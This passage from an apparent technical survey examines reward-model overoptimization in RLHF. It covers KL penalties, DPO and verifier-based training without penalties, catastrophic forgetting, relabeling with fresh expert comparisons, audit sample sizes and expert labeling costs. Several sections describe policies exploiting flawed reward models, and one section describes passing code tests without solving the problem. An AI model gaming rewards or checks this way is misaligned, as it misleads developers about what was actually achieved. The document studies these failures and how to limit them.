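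DPO and similar methods produce the same hump. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using three such methods and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the penalty weakened, and runs with weak penalties often did best after a quarter of the data. Gao's formula fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well. The largest model showed little or no decline under IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and the rejected output.

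Rafailov and colleagues also found a less obvious drawback of tight limits. An output's length alone predicted the logarithm of its density ratio better in small models than in large ones, and better under tight limits than under loose ones. They hypothesize that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest feature that separates good outputs from bad. If that is right, a tight limit affects what the policy learns as well as how much, and much of the change in a policy that stays close to the reference may be toward longer answers.

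### When the labels are unreliable

A policy constraint holds back capability especially when the reference policy and the labels are both poor. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied this situation by using small language models as the experts. In one setting, a 2-billion-parameter model learned from correct solutions to half of a set of grade-school math problems, then wrote solutions to the other half, many of them wrong. A second small model learned to judge which of two solutions was better, but it also made mistakes. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the flawed solutions served as the reference policy and as the starting point for several rounds of DPO. In each round, the small judge compared new outputs from the current policy. Other settings used database queries, instruction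 following and a 70-billion-parameter policy.

The reference policy solved more problems than its small teacher but far fewer than a model trained on correct solutions. It had learned some of the teacher's errors, and unlearning them required large changes to the policy. When Ye and colleagues replaced the small judge with one that always chose the better answer, weaker penalties for moving away from the reference policy gave consistently better results, and the runs that moved furthest from it tended to improve most. With the small judge, weak penalties caused overoptimization. Improvement required a strong penalty, which also limited how much the policy could improve. Across four settings, DPO with the small judge improved little on the reference policy or made it worse.

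Every round began with labels on the policy's own recent outputs, so lost coverage can explain at most part of this. Being more selective about the labels helped somewhat. After one round, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 36% of the math problems when DPO used only the 15% of comparisons in which the judge was most confident, and 32% when it used all the comparisons.

Iterative label refinement instead uses the judge's comparisons to repair the training examples. It splits the examples into two halves, trains a model on each, and has each model write new answers for the other half. A new answer replaces the existing one if the judge prefers it, with replacements capped at 15% of the dataset per round in most of the experiments. A fresh model then trains on the revised examples. This improved on the reference policy in all four settings, and even one round moved the policy much further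 from the reference policy than DPO did. Replacing answers without consulting the judge made performance worse, so even poor comparisons were useful. The likely advantage is that the judge only chooses between two existing answers, and no policy trains directly to produce whatever the judge overrates.

The result was milder in a study with people. Online workers wrote 1,000 answers to general instructions, with one to two minutes for each, and had 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. One worker wrote that a random forest, a machine-learning method, was a forest missing from maps, and another later replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds of 1,000 comparisons per method, label refinement improved steadily. DPO improved slowly with a strong penalty, and with a weak one it improved quickly and then stalled. This pattern resembled the one in simulations with flawed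 examples but accurate comparisons, which suggests that hurried people still compared these answers fairly well.

Ye and colleagues tested only DPO, so their results don't show whether the same dilemma arises for PPO with a separate reward model. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted gives some reason to expect that it would, since less reliable labels should mean a larger β, which makes the peak earlier and lower.

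### Rewards that a program can check

Many developers of reasoning models have loosened or dropped the KL penalty. They train on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, so they need no reward model. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the usual argument that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from where it started, whereas a model learning to reason at length has to change a great deal, so the restriction is unnecessary. The system's reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and −1 otherwise. Its developers chose such a rule because policies tend to exploit reward models.

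Even when the reward has no errors, a penalty can keep a policy from reliably solving a problem that the reference policy rarely solves. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one nothing. The closest policy that always solves the problem is the reference policy restricted to its correct answers, at a distance of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. By the formula for π*, the best policy under a penalty with β = 0.1 solves the problem 96% of the time, but with β = 0.2 it does so only 13% of the time.

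*DAPO* dropped the penalty but did not isolate how much this contributed to its results. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Five changes, added one at a time, raised the score to 50%, but removing the penalty was not one of them. One of the five loosened a different constraint. PPO and GRPO normally give no credit for raising a token's probability by more than 20% in a single update, so a token with a probability of 0.01 can reach only about 0.012. Raising this limit to 28% coincided with an increase in the score from 36% to 38%, less than one problem on a thirty-problem exam. Later systems, including *UloRL* (2025) and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), have also trained without the penalty.

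NVIDIA's work on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) kept the KL penalty. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that the case for dropping it applies mainly to raw pretrained models. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason coherently, and found that a small penalty (β = 0.0001) stabilized training and helped keep the outputs varied. Taken at face value, this β subtracts only 0.01 points from the reward for 100 nats of movement, so the penalty can hardly have limited distance the way an RLHF penalty does.

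Even so, they report that as the policy moved away from the reference, the KL term could come to dominate training and make updates smaller and smaller. They therefore reset the reference policy whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they simply extended the first of their eight runs, scores on programming-contest problems dropped sharply, and a reset restored progress. The final model improved on its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles, though part of the last gain came from learning to put answers in the required format. The recipe as a whole worked, but the results do not isolate the effect of moving the reference, because each reset also cleared the optimizer's state and some came with new data, a changed reward or more samples per prompt.

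*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to keep a small penalty. Without one, a policy that repeats one correct answer earns the same pass/fail reward as a policy that preserves the full variety of correct answers. With a penalty, as its weight β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers, which keeps that variety.

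### Why this does not carry over to learned rewards

A program that compares an answer with the known solution stays equally accurate throughout training because its accuracy does not depend on which outputs experts have seen. A reward model's accuracy does, so it may fall as the policy changes. In the three-answer example, removing the penalty would drive the policy entirely to C, the answer that the experts like least, while the proxy reward kept rising. The success of reasoning models trained without a KL penalty is therefore evidence of how much penalties limit capability when the reward is reliable, but it gives little reason to think that removing the penalty is safe when training against a reward model.

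By the formula for π*, resetting the reference policy should have no advantage over weakening the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this with a learned reward model. After 1,200 steps, proxy reward was about the same with and without resets, as expected, but gold reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper attributes the difference to the path that training takes, which the formula leaves out because it describes only the final optimum. Resets may therefore work better than the formula suggests, but the result does not show how many are safe.

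Automatic checkers also make mistakes. A policy can cheat by passing a program's tests without solving the problem, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyzes how much a KL penalty helps. Staying close to the reference policy limits how much the probability of cheating can change. This keeps cheating rare only if the reference policy seldom cheats and the distance is small, because the penalty depends only on the probabilities of answers, not on whether they are honest. At ordinary distances, cheating can still increase sharply. If the reference policy cheats once in 10,000 attempts, a policy within 8 nats of it can cheat 90% of the time. Developers who drop the penalty because a program checks the answers are therefore relying on the quality of that program.

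### Protecting existing skills

Limiting how far a policy moves from its starting point may have a benefit unrelated to errors in the reward. Models that learn a new task often get worse at old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can, then tested skills unrelated to the new task. At similar performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their old skills, while fine-tuned models got worse at them.

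KL divergence from the original model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting regardless of the training method. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the model's parameters predicted forgetting much less well. Shenfeld and colleagues then built a set of correct labels for the image task that required the least possible divergence. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so divergence seems to matter more than the training method.

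This gives developers a reason to prefer the nearest of several equally good policies, but it is weaker support for an explicit penalty, because the reinforcement-learning runs used none. They stayed close because each update reweighted outputs that the policy already produced. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions and with a pass/fail reward, such training ends at the nearest policy that always succeeds. But in the NVIDIA experiments, a policy trained with plain GRPO and no penalty quickly lost most of its variety.

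The divergence that best predicted forgetting, KL(π₀‖π), also runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. It averages over the original model's outputs, so it grows when the new policy stops doing things the original did, whereas the usual penalty responds mainly to outputs that have become more common. If the original model gives a certain kind of answer 10% of the time and training reduces this to once in 100,000, the divergence that predicts forgetting is 0.83 nats, but the one developers usually penalize is only 0.11. In the image experiment, the usual direction predicted forgetting nearly as well, at 93%, so the distinction may matter little in many cases.

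Other evidence linking KL divergence to forgetting is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning moved models less and caused less forgetting than fine-tuning. But across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and lost performance was only 0.52, so divergence accounted for about a quarter of the variation in lost performance. Some models that moved further forgot less. The paper estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so noise may partly explain the weaker correlation. Shenfeld and colleagues have no explanation for why moving further on a new task would damage old skills, and they did not test the relationship in the largest models.

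## Collecting new labels on the current policy's outputs

Relabeling lets the policy keep changing because experts label its new outputs. In each round, the developers test the reward model on the policy's current outputs. If the scores have become unreliable, they sample outputs from the policy, pay experts to compare them, decide what to do with the old labels, and train a new reward model. They then continue policy training from either the current policy or an earlier one.

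### Testing the reward model on current outputs

The easiest audit is to measure the current policy's KL divergence from the policy whose outputs were labeled. This requires no expert, but it is a poor guide to whether the reward model's scores are wrong. At a divergence of only 0.08 nats, the policy can produce a kind of output that no expert has seen. But when Ziegler and colleagues let a policy move 10 nats on a simple writing task, they found that labeling its current outputs added no benefit.

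Measuring disagreement among reward models needs no new labels either. Developers train several models on the same labels from different random starts and compare their scores for current outputs. The models should agree where the labels determine the score, and can differ more elsewhere. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, saw this in a small simulated world of two rooms joined by a doorway, where an agent earned reward for staying in one room. The labels rarely covered the other room, and single reward models gave some places there spuriously high scores. Averaging five models reduced those scores. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), recommends tracking disagreement among verifiers during training and looking for outputs with unusually high scores but weak support from independent checks.

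Agreement between reward models is weak evidence that their scores are right, though, because the models can share a flaw. In the three-answer example, reward models trained on separate sets of 10,000 old pairs would mostly add between 0.4 and 0.6 points per hundred words, and all of them would rank C, the worst answer, first.

The direct test is to have experts compare random pairs of current outputs and to count how often the reward model predicts their choice. If its true accuracy is p and the developers collect m labels on different prompts, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

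1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/m)

For an accuracy of 70% and a margin of 5 percentage points, m is 1.96² · 0.7 · 0.3/0.05², or about 320 labels. Halving the margin takes four times as many. Detecting a decline takes more labels than measuring accuracy once. If measured accuracy is 75% in one audit of 320 labels and 70% in a later one of the same size, the difference has a margin of 7 points, so the decline could be chance. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes about 610 labels in each audit. A few dozen labels would be enough to detect a collapse like the one in the three-answer example, from 89% to 9%.

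To interpret an accuracy of 70%, developers need to know how often experts agree with one another. In the Reddit summarization project, where researchers agreed on 73% of comparisons, 70% would be close to the best possible score. Accuracy can also fall without the reward model getting worse, because the policy's outputs have become more alike and are harder to compare. Repeated labels help to distinguish these cases, and Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five labelers each for this purpose. The audited pairs also have to be a random sample. If developers pick the pairs on which reward models disagree most, they measure accuracy on hard cases rather than on the policy's usual outputs.

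Held-out pairs from the old policy cannot replace new labels. *ECHO* (2026) found that preference optimization can ruin a policy's outputs even while the policy still ranks held-out pairs accurately. Across training runs, ranking accuracy was negatively correlated (−0.78) with an external judge's verdicts. *ECHO* traces the collapse to a shift inside the model that is common to chosen and rejected outputs and barely changes the loss.

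When an answer key exists, developers can check every output without new expert labels. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked all 25,600 answers that a 1.7-billion-parameter policy produced in each 100-step training run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's actual accuracy throughout, so the reward model did not come to overrate the policy as a whole over this short training period. Such an audit can save developers from paying for a round of labeling when a change in the policy doesn't require one.

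Audit labels are not wasted if the reward model fails. Ziegler and colleagues added the labels from their regular checks on the policy to the reward model's training data. (Labels used this way can no longer test the model that learned from them.)

### Choosing which outputs to compare

Pairs drawn from the current policy train the reward model to distinguish among the outputs it now has to score, but they don't show whether those outputs as a group are better or worse than what the policy produced before. If the policy in the three-answer example produced only C, experts would only compare C with C and never learn that A is better. Comparing current outputs with the reference policy's outputs would show this. Ziegler and colleagues used both types of comparison. For training, labelers chose the best of four outputs to the same prompt, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more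 outputs. To check progress, labelers chose among two outputs from the original policy and two from the current one.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, rely mainly on comparisons with a reference policy. They use expert comparisons to learn a correction to a reward function written by a person. Training discourages corrections where the original function agrees with the experts. Where the two disagree, training tends to lower the score of the behavior the experts rejected, because written rewards usually fail by valuing something too highly. On a set of simulated tasks where the written reward leads to bad behavior, this method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

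Another option is to sample more outputs than the experts will see and show them only an informative pair. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) drew sixteen outputs for each prompt and picked the pair for which 100 small reward models' predictions of the better output varied most. The small models shared one large network and added less than 5% to its size. One prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

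### Continuous and batched collection

Under continuous collection, experts label outputs while the policy is training. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on 2 million outputs and set the number of labels that they wanted before the nth output:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

Here N₀ is the number of labels at the start and N is the final total. Under this formula, half of the new labels are due in the first 29% of training and three quarters by the midpoint. Policy training paused whenever labeling fell behind this schedule. After fitting the first reward model, Ziegler and colleagues retrained it 19 times, with the same number of new labels between retrainings, so most of the retrainings also came early. Each retraining started from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. The policy continued training from its current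 state.

This schedule suits a policy that changes fastest at the beginning. It would suit training without a KL penalty less well, because most of the policy's change then happens in the second half of training, when only a quarter of the new labels are collected.

Batched collection alternates between training the policy against a fixed reward model and having experts label a batch of the trained policy's outputs. Each batch can take much longer, and developers can fix problems in one stage without breaking the other. Ziegler and colleagues found continuous collection hard to run and recommended batches for future work.

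Asghari and colleagues compared both approaches with training on labels for the original policy's outputs only. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google, and a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels in place of experts. In the batched version, they collected 25,600 labels each round, then retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the labels so far. In the continuous version, they updated both models after every 64 labels and never restarted. With the same number of labels, both versions did much better than training on the original policy's outputs. Asghari and colleagues note that batches help more when rounds are shorter, but shorter rounds require training new models more often.

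Continuous updates avoid that expense, but in earlier continuous methods, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. The training signal for an output was originally the predicted probability that it beats the other output in its pair, minus one half. The two signals in a pair canceled, so if one was 0.2, the other was −0.2. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number to every signal, and performance no longer collapsed. This gave better results than reverting to a policy from before the collapse or lowering the learning rate.

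With this change and the selection of informative pairs, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the results of 200,000 labels from the original policy. The tenfold saving can't be attributed to fresh labels alone, both because of the pair selection and because the continuous methods trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen outputs, while the baseline used random pairs.

### Fresh and old labels at equal counts

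Ziegler and colleagues tested this more directly, using human labelers. For summarization, they trained one policy with 60,000 labels collected continuously during training and another with 60,000 labels on the original policy's outputs. Three labelers then compared the two policies' summaries of each of 1,024 articles. The policy trained with fresh labels won 64% of the comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

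The paper's introduction gives the figure for Reddit posts as 71%, but the results table gives 64%. With 1,024 articles, sampling error is only about 3 points either way, so the two numbers probably come from different evaluations. The table is the safer source because it includes how the labelers made their judgments.

On two simpler tasks, fresh labels made little difference. The policies continued passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, with 5,000 labels for each. Policies trained with fresh labels won 50% of the comparisons for cheerfulness and 52% for description. Quadrupling the number of old labels to 20,000 also had little effect, with win rates of 52% and 53%. Apparently, the reward model had learned all it needed from the first few thousand labels and remained reliable after the policy had moved 6 to 10 nats.

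Even the summarization result is less certain than its sampling error suggests, because separate training runs can turn out differently with the same kind of labels, and repeating the runs with human labelers was too expensive. On ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, fresh labels had an advantage of about 3 points on news articles and 0.1 on Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the 3-point gap may be largely noise. Noise can even make extra labels look harmful. In another of their comparisons, the Reddit policy with 60,000 fresh labels won only 40% of the time against one with 30,000. Noise may therefore also account for part of the 64%.

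The labelers' habits also matter. On Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 fresh labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. On news articles, the figures were 98% and 84%. Copying usually keeps a summary accurate, and a hurried labeler can check it quickly. The comparison therefore shows that fresh labels brought the policy closer to what these labelers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted.

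### Four rounds with simulated experts

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, were able to repeat their runs because a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared two outputs from the latest policy for each of 1,000 instructions. The researchers then retrained the reward model, ran PPO for 6,000 steps and measured gold reward on 2,000 other instructions. They usually ran each method with eight random seeds. The KL penalty was so weak (β = 0.0001) that policies could reach a KL divergence of more than 200 nats.

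The table compares ways of using the labels when the policy restarts from the original in every round.

| Labels behind the reward model | Number of labels | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Round one | 1,000 | Falls below zero beyond about 200 nats |
| Round four, newest labels only | 1,000 | Stays positive even at high divergence |
| Round four, equal samples from every round | 1,000 | Slightly higher than with the newest labels only |
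| Round four, all labels pooled | 4,000 | Highest, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

The first two rows isolate the effect of freshness by comparing reward models that each learned from 1,000 labels. The one trained on labels of a recently trained policy's outputs stayed much more reliable. However, the newest-only condition has four seeds instead of eight, and developers still have to buy 4,000 labels in total to reach round four. Replacing three quarters of the newest labels with older ones changed little, which suggests that a modest share of fresh labels provides most of the benefit.

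Pooling increases the number of labels, and it did best of the three methods. The methods already ranked in the same order in the second round. No run trained a reward model on 4,000 labels from the original policy, so the experiment does not show how much worse the pooled model would have been with only old labels.

Gains shrank with each round and mostly disappeared after the third. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round under every method. To locate it, Wolf and colleagues put proxy and gold rewards on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In each round, the two distributions grew more similar until the policy's outputs resembled the labeled ones, then diverged again as the policy moved away from them, fastest in round one. Average scores can hide this divergence because a few badly overrated outputs hardly change the average, even though training favors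 those outputs.

Developers can combine the reward models from successive rounds instead of training one on an ever larger pool of labels. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods did much better than the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score came close to pooling the labels by round four, but both require running several reward models during policy training.

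### Why old labels keep their value

Old labels remain useful even when the policy no longer produces the outputs they describe. In the earlier three-answer example, the reward model scores only length. Suppose labels are unlimited and each round restarts from the original policy with β = 0.16.

| Round | Newest labels only | Average gold reward | All labels pooled | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
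| 1 | 64% C | −0.39 | 64% C | −0.39 |
| 2 | More than 99% A | 0.00 | More than 99% A | 0.00 |
| 3 | 98% C | −0.97 | More than 99% A | 0.00 |
| 4 | More than 99% A | 0.00 | More than 99% A | 0.00 |

The reward model learns from the round-two labels that C is bad, and the policy switches to A. In the next round, almost every informative pair compares A with B. A reward model trained on only the newest labels then favors longer answers, and the policy returns to C. Pooling labels across rounds keeps the evidence against C and ends the cycle. But the policy still never settles on B, the best answer, because a reward model that gives a constant number of points per hundred words can't rank B first. A reward model that could score each answer separately would learn the right order from the pooled labels, and the policy would choose B 98% of the time.

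Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can even reinforce the errors that a policy exploits. Ordinary policy training treats the reward model as fixed, although the policy's outputs determine what the next reward model will learn. Taking this influence into account adds a term to the reward. In its simplest approximation, the term for an output is

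−(r − u) · g

where r is the reward model's score, u is the output's true value, and g measures how strongly training on the output changes its own score. The term is negative for overrated outputs, whose scores new labels should soon reduce. Ordinary training leaves it out and continues to pursue them.

They tested this in a simulation where the reward model was a small neural network that learned from only the 50 most recent outputs. The policy approached the best action and then drifted away under ordinary training, but reached it with the correction. The failure was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and ordinary relabeling worked substantially better with a larger one. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model, with a second language model as the expert. With r − u calculated from the simulated expert's own preferences, the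 correction won 63% of the non-tied comparisons on 817 questions. A practical version, which estimates the error from how scores changed at the last retraining, won 55%. Both sides of this comparison used relabeling, so it doesn't show that relabeling was worse than keeping the first reward model.

McKinney and colleagues found another reason to keep old labels. They trained a reward model and a policy together over many rounds, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. They kept the number of labels the same but varied how long the first policy trained between batches of labels, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. With longer training, the first policy ran better, but new policies trained on the resulting reward model did worse.

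McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that a well-trained policy mostly runs well, so the labels contain few examples of poor or mediocre running. They think the reward model then guides a new policy badly while it is still learning to run. In their simpler two-room world, the length of training had no clear effect, and the number of reward models mattered more. When they used a single reward model, new policies often did much worse than the first one, but when they averaged five, every new policy did at least as well.

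Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have since repeated this kind of test with their repaired reward functions. New policies generally learned well from them, but in one environment performance declined with longer training. It may help that their method keeps every comparison from earlier rounds and starts from a reward function that already covers ordinary behavior.

Language-model policies seldom start from random behavior, so a reward model has to score a narrower range of outputs during training. This may be why Wolf and colleagues could restart from the original policy with only the newest labels and still improve on round one. Deleting old labels is still likely to make the reward model less reliable on outputs that the policy produces early in training.

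### Where policy training restarts

The starting point can affect the final policy because training stops before it reaches the optimum, π*, and because developers often replace the reference policy when they change the starting point. If training reached π* with the same reference policy, the starting point shouldn't matter, since it doesn't appear in the formula for π*.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to choose the starting policy for each round. They restarted from the original policy, continued from the latest policy, or interpolated between the parameters of the latest policy and those of the policy it had started from. In the last two cases, they measured the KL penalty from the new starting policy, so divergence from the original policy accumulated over the rounds.

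Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. It discards whatever the policy learned from earlier reward models, including their mistakes, and keeps only the labels. It also discards real progress, which the policy has to relearn in the next run within the same number of steps.

Continuing from the latest policy often failed. Policies that had overoptimized in the first round did so again in the second, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original used labels from every round in the same way and kept improving, so the labels did not cause the failure. The intermediate starting point gave steady improvement on average, and a larger reward model helped considerably, but the runs that had overoptimized most severely did not recover.

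Correcting the reward model doesn't automatically correct the policy, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the policy samples. If earlier training has made good outputs extremely rare, the policy may not produce one for the new reward model to score. Continuous methods carry this risk in every run because the policy never restarts. Ziegler and colleagues limited the risk with a KL penalty, and Asghari and colleagues penalized movement away from a running average of the policy's recent parameters.

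Restarting may also explain part of the fading gains. If every round trains from the same policy for the same number of steps, later rounds tend to produce outputs similar to those the experts have already compared. The new labels then add less information to the reward model's training data.

### Outputs too similar to compare

Relabeling depends on variety in the policy's outputs, and policy training reduces it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that both RLHF and DPO greatly overrepresent the majority preference. Suppose that the reference policy produces two outputs equally often and that experts prefer the first 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first output's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. By the formula for π*, the ratio of the two probabilities becomes

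(0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

For β = 0.1 this is about 58, so the policy gives the first output 98% of the time. If the developers now draw 1,000 pairs from this policy, only about 33 will contain both outputs, and the rest will compare an output with itself. A slight preference, perhaps only for one synonym over another, has removed most of the information from the next round of labels.

Real outputs are rarely identical word for word, but they can differ in ways that don't matter to experts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF with PPO reduces variety in summaries, both for a single prompt and across prompts. How much variety is lost, and at what stage of training, differs between model families. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the policy generated eight answers to each problem during training, and in 57% of the groups all eight were right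 or all eight were wrong. An expert who judged only correctness could not rank the answers in those groups.

More labels on pairs of outputs that do not differ in substance are of little use. Developers can instead draw many outputs per prompt and send experts only those that differ in substance, as Asghari and colleagues did, or compare current outputs with those of the reference policy. The first method works only if the policy sometimes produces a different output. The second works even if the policy always gives the same answer, but it teaches the reward model only how that answer compares with older ones. Neither method makes the policy's outputs more varied. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, variety declined most when training continued from the latest policy, and restarting from the original policy restored it.

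## What expert relabeling costs

Every round of relabeling takes expert hours, delays policy training, and requires quality control and engineering. Expert hours are the easiest part to estimate. If developers need N usable labels, a round costs about

N · h · w/(s · k)

where h is the number of hours an expert spends on one label, w is the expert's hourly pay, s is the share of the developers' payment that reaches the expert, and k is the share of labels that the developers keep after quality checks.

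### What experts earn

Developers seldom publish what they pay for a comparison, but news outlets have reported hourly rates, many of them for Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits experts for AI developers. In January 2026, Mercor claimed on its website that it paid an average of $86 an hour (Fortune, 2026). By September the company put the average at about $105, according to Emarat Al Youm's *تدريب" الذكاء الاصطناعي و"زرع المعلومات في رأسه* (2026), which draws partly on a New York Times report.

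Specialists can earn much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports advertised rates that Bloomberg collected, and Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* lists rates from Mercor's advertisements.

| Work | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General tasks, such as reviewing AI search results | about $50 | Emarat Al Youm |
| Software engineering | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
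| Law | $60 to $150 | Dagens PS |
| Medicine | $110 to $250 | Dagens PS |
| Psychiatry | up to $350 | Emarat Al Youm |
| Civil rights law | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Management consulting and investment banking | $300 to $500 | Emarat Al Youm |

Most of these are offers, and recruiters have a reason to advertise their best ones. Rates also differ widely between companies. For law, medicine and finance, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job-board aggregator AITraining.jobs, lists one company advertising $300 an hour and another $24, although such a broad category probably mixes quite different jobs.

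Developers pay more than the expert receives. Sacra, an investment-research company, estimates that Mercor pays contractors 60% to 70% of its gross revenue. At that share, a developer pays $150 to $175 for an hour of work that earns the expert $105.

### Short answers and agent transcripts

Suppose an expert needs five minutes to compare two short answers. Ten thousand comparisons then take about 830 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work for one person. Now suppose the policy is an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, and that an expert needs an hour to read the transcript of one attempt. Comparing two attempts takes two hours, and 10,000 comparisons take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. At $105 an hour, the two cases look like this:

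| | Two short answers | Two agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert pay per comparison | $8.75 | $210 |
| Expert pay for 10,000 comparisons | $87,500 | $2.1 million |
| Developer's cost for 10,000 comparisons | $125,000 to $146,000 | $3.0 to $3.5 million |
| Expert pay for an audit of 320 comparisons | $2,800 | $67,200 |

The reading times are assumptions, but expert tasks that last hours do exist. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on Mercor's workers, describes a project in which each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. (Those workers were writing questions, ideal answers and grading criteria, which is slower than choosing between two finished answers.)

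A comparison yields at most one bit of information, however long it takes. An expert who has spent two hours reading could also note which step went wrong. Ziegler and colleagues also suggest asking labelers to describe an output's problems or propose a correction, but their reason is that two people who disagree about which summary is better may still agree that each has found a real fault.

Long tasks also make automatic checks more attractive. Suppose an expert needs five hours to write a reliable check for one task. In that time, the expert could make 60 comparisons of short answers but only two and a half comparisons of transcripts. Once written, the check can score any number of attempts, including those by later policies, as long as the policy doesn't learn to exploit it. But many tasks have no such check. As 凤凰网 points out, a program can test whether code runs, but there is no comparable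 test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies therefore pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work, which AI judges can apply more cheaply than experts can.

Computing a policy constraint doesn't require an expert to read transcripts, so constraints gain an advantage over relabeling as transcripts get longer. But a fixed limit on the KL divergence of a whole transcript also becomes more restrictive, because that divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each token. A limit of 10 nats allows an average of 0.05 nats per token in a 200-token answer, but only 0.0001 in a transcript of 100,000 tokens. A developer who wants a long-running agent to change its behavior substantially may find that fresh labels are too expensive and that a tight constraint prevents the change. Where reliable automatic checks exist, they are the best option.

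### Waiting for labels

The delay depends on how many experts work at once. A hundred experts each working 20 hours a week would finish 10,000 comparisons of short answers in about three days, but 10,000 transcript comparisons would take them ten weeks. Four such rounds would take 40 weeks, plus training time. Hiring more experts shortens the wait if they are available. Mercor's chief executive claims that demand is three to four times what the company can supply, according to Dagens PS.

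Collecting labels continuously means waiting for experts many times during training instead of once. Asghari and colleagues updated their models after every 64 labels, which was practical because a simulated expert answered immediately. Collecting 20,000 labels this way takes about 310 updates. If people needed an hour to return each batch, and training stopped in the meantime, the waits would total 13 days. If each comparison of transcripts took two hours, the total would be 26 days, even with 64 experts available around the clock.

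Training can continue during labeling if developers accept slightly outdated labels. Ziegler and colleagues aimed to keep at least 1,000 requests waiting so that labelers always had work. The queued outputs came from slightly earlier versions of the policy. Longer tasks slow the queue, so the policy can change more before the labels arrive.

### What made continuous collection hard

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels continuously had produced their best summaries but had major disadvantages. Their system gathered labels, retrained the reward model and trained the policy in one interleaved process, which made the software much more complicated and slower to develop. A bug in any part could break the whole run. Experiments were also hard to debug because the researchers could seldom change one part while keeping the others constant. They often had to switch to training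 a reward model separately on a fixed set of labels, solve the problem there, and switch back until the next problem came up.

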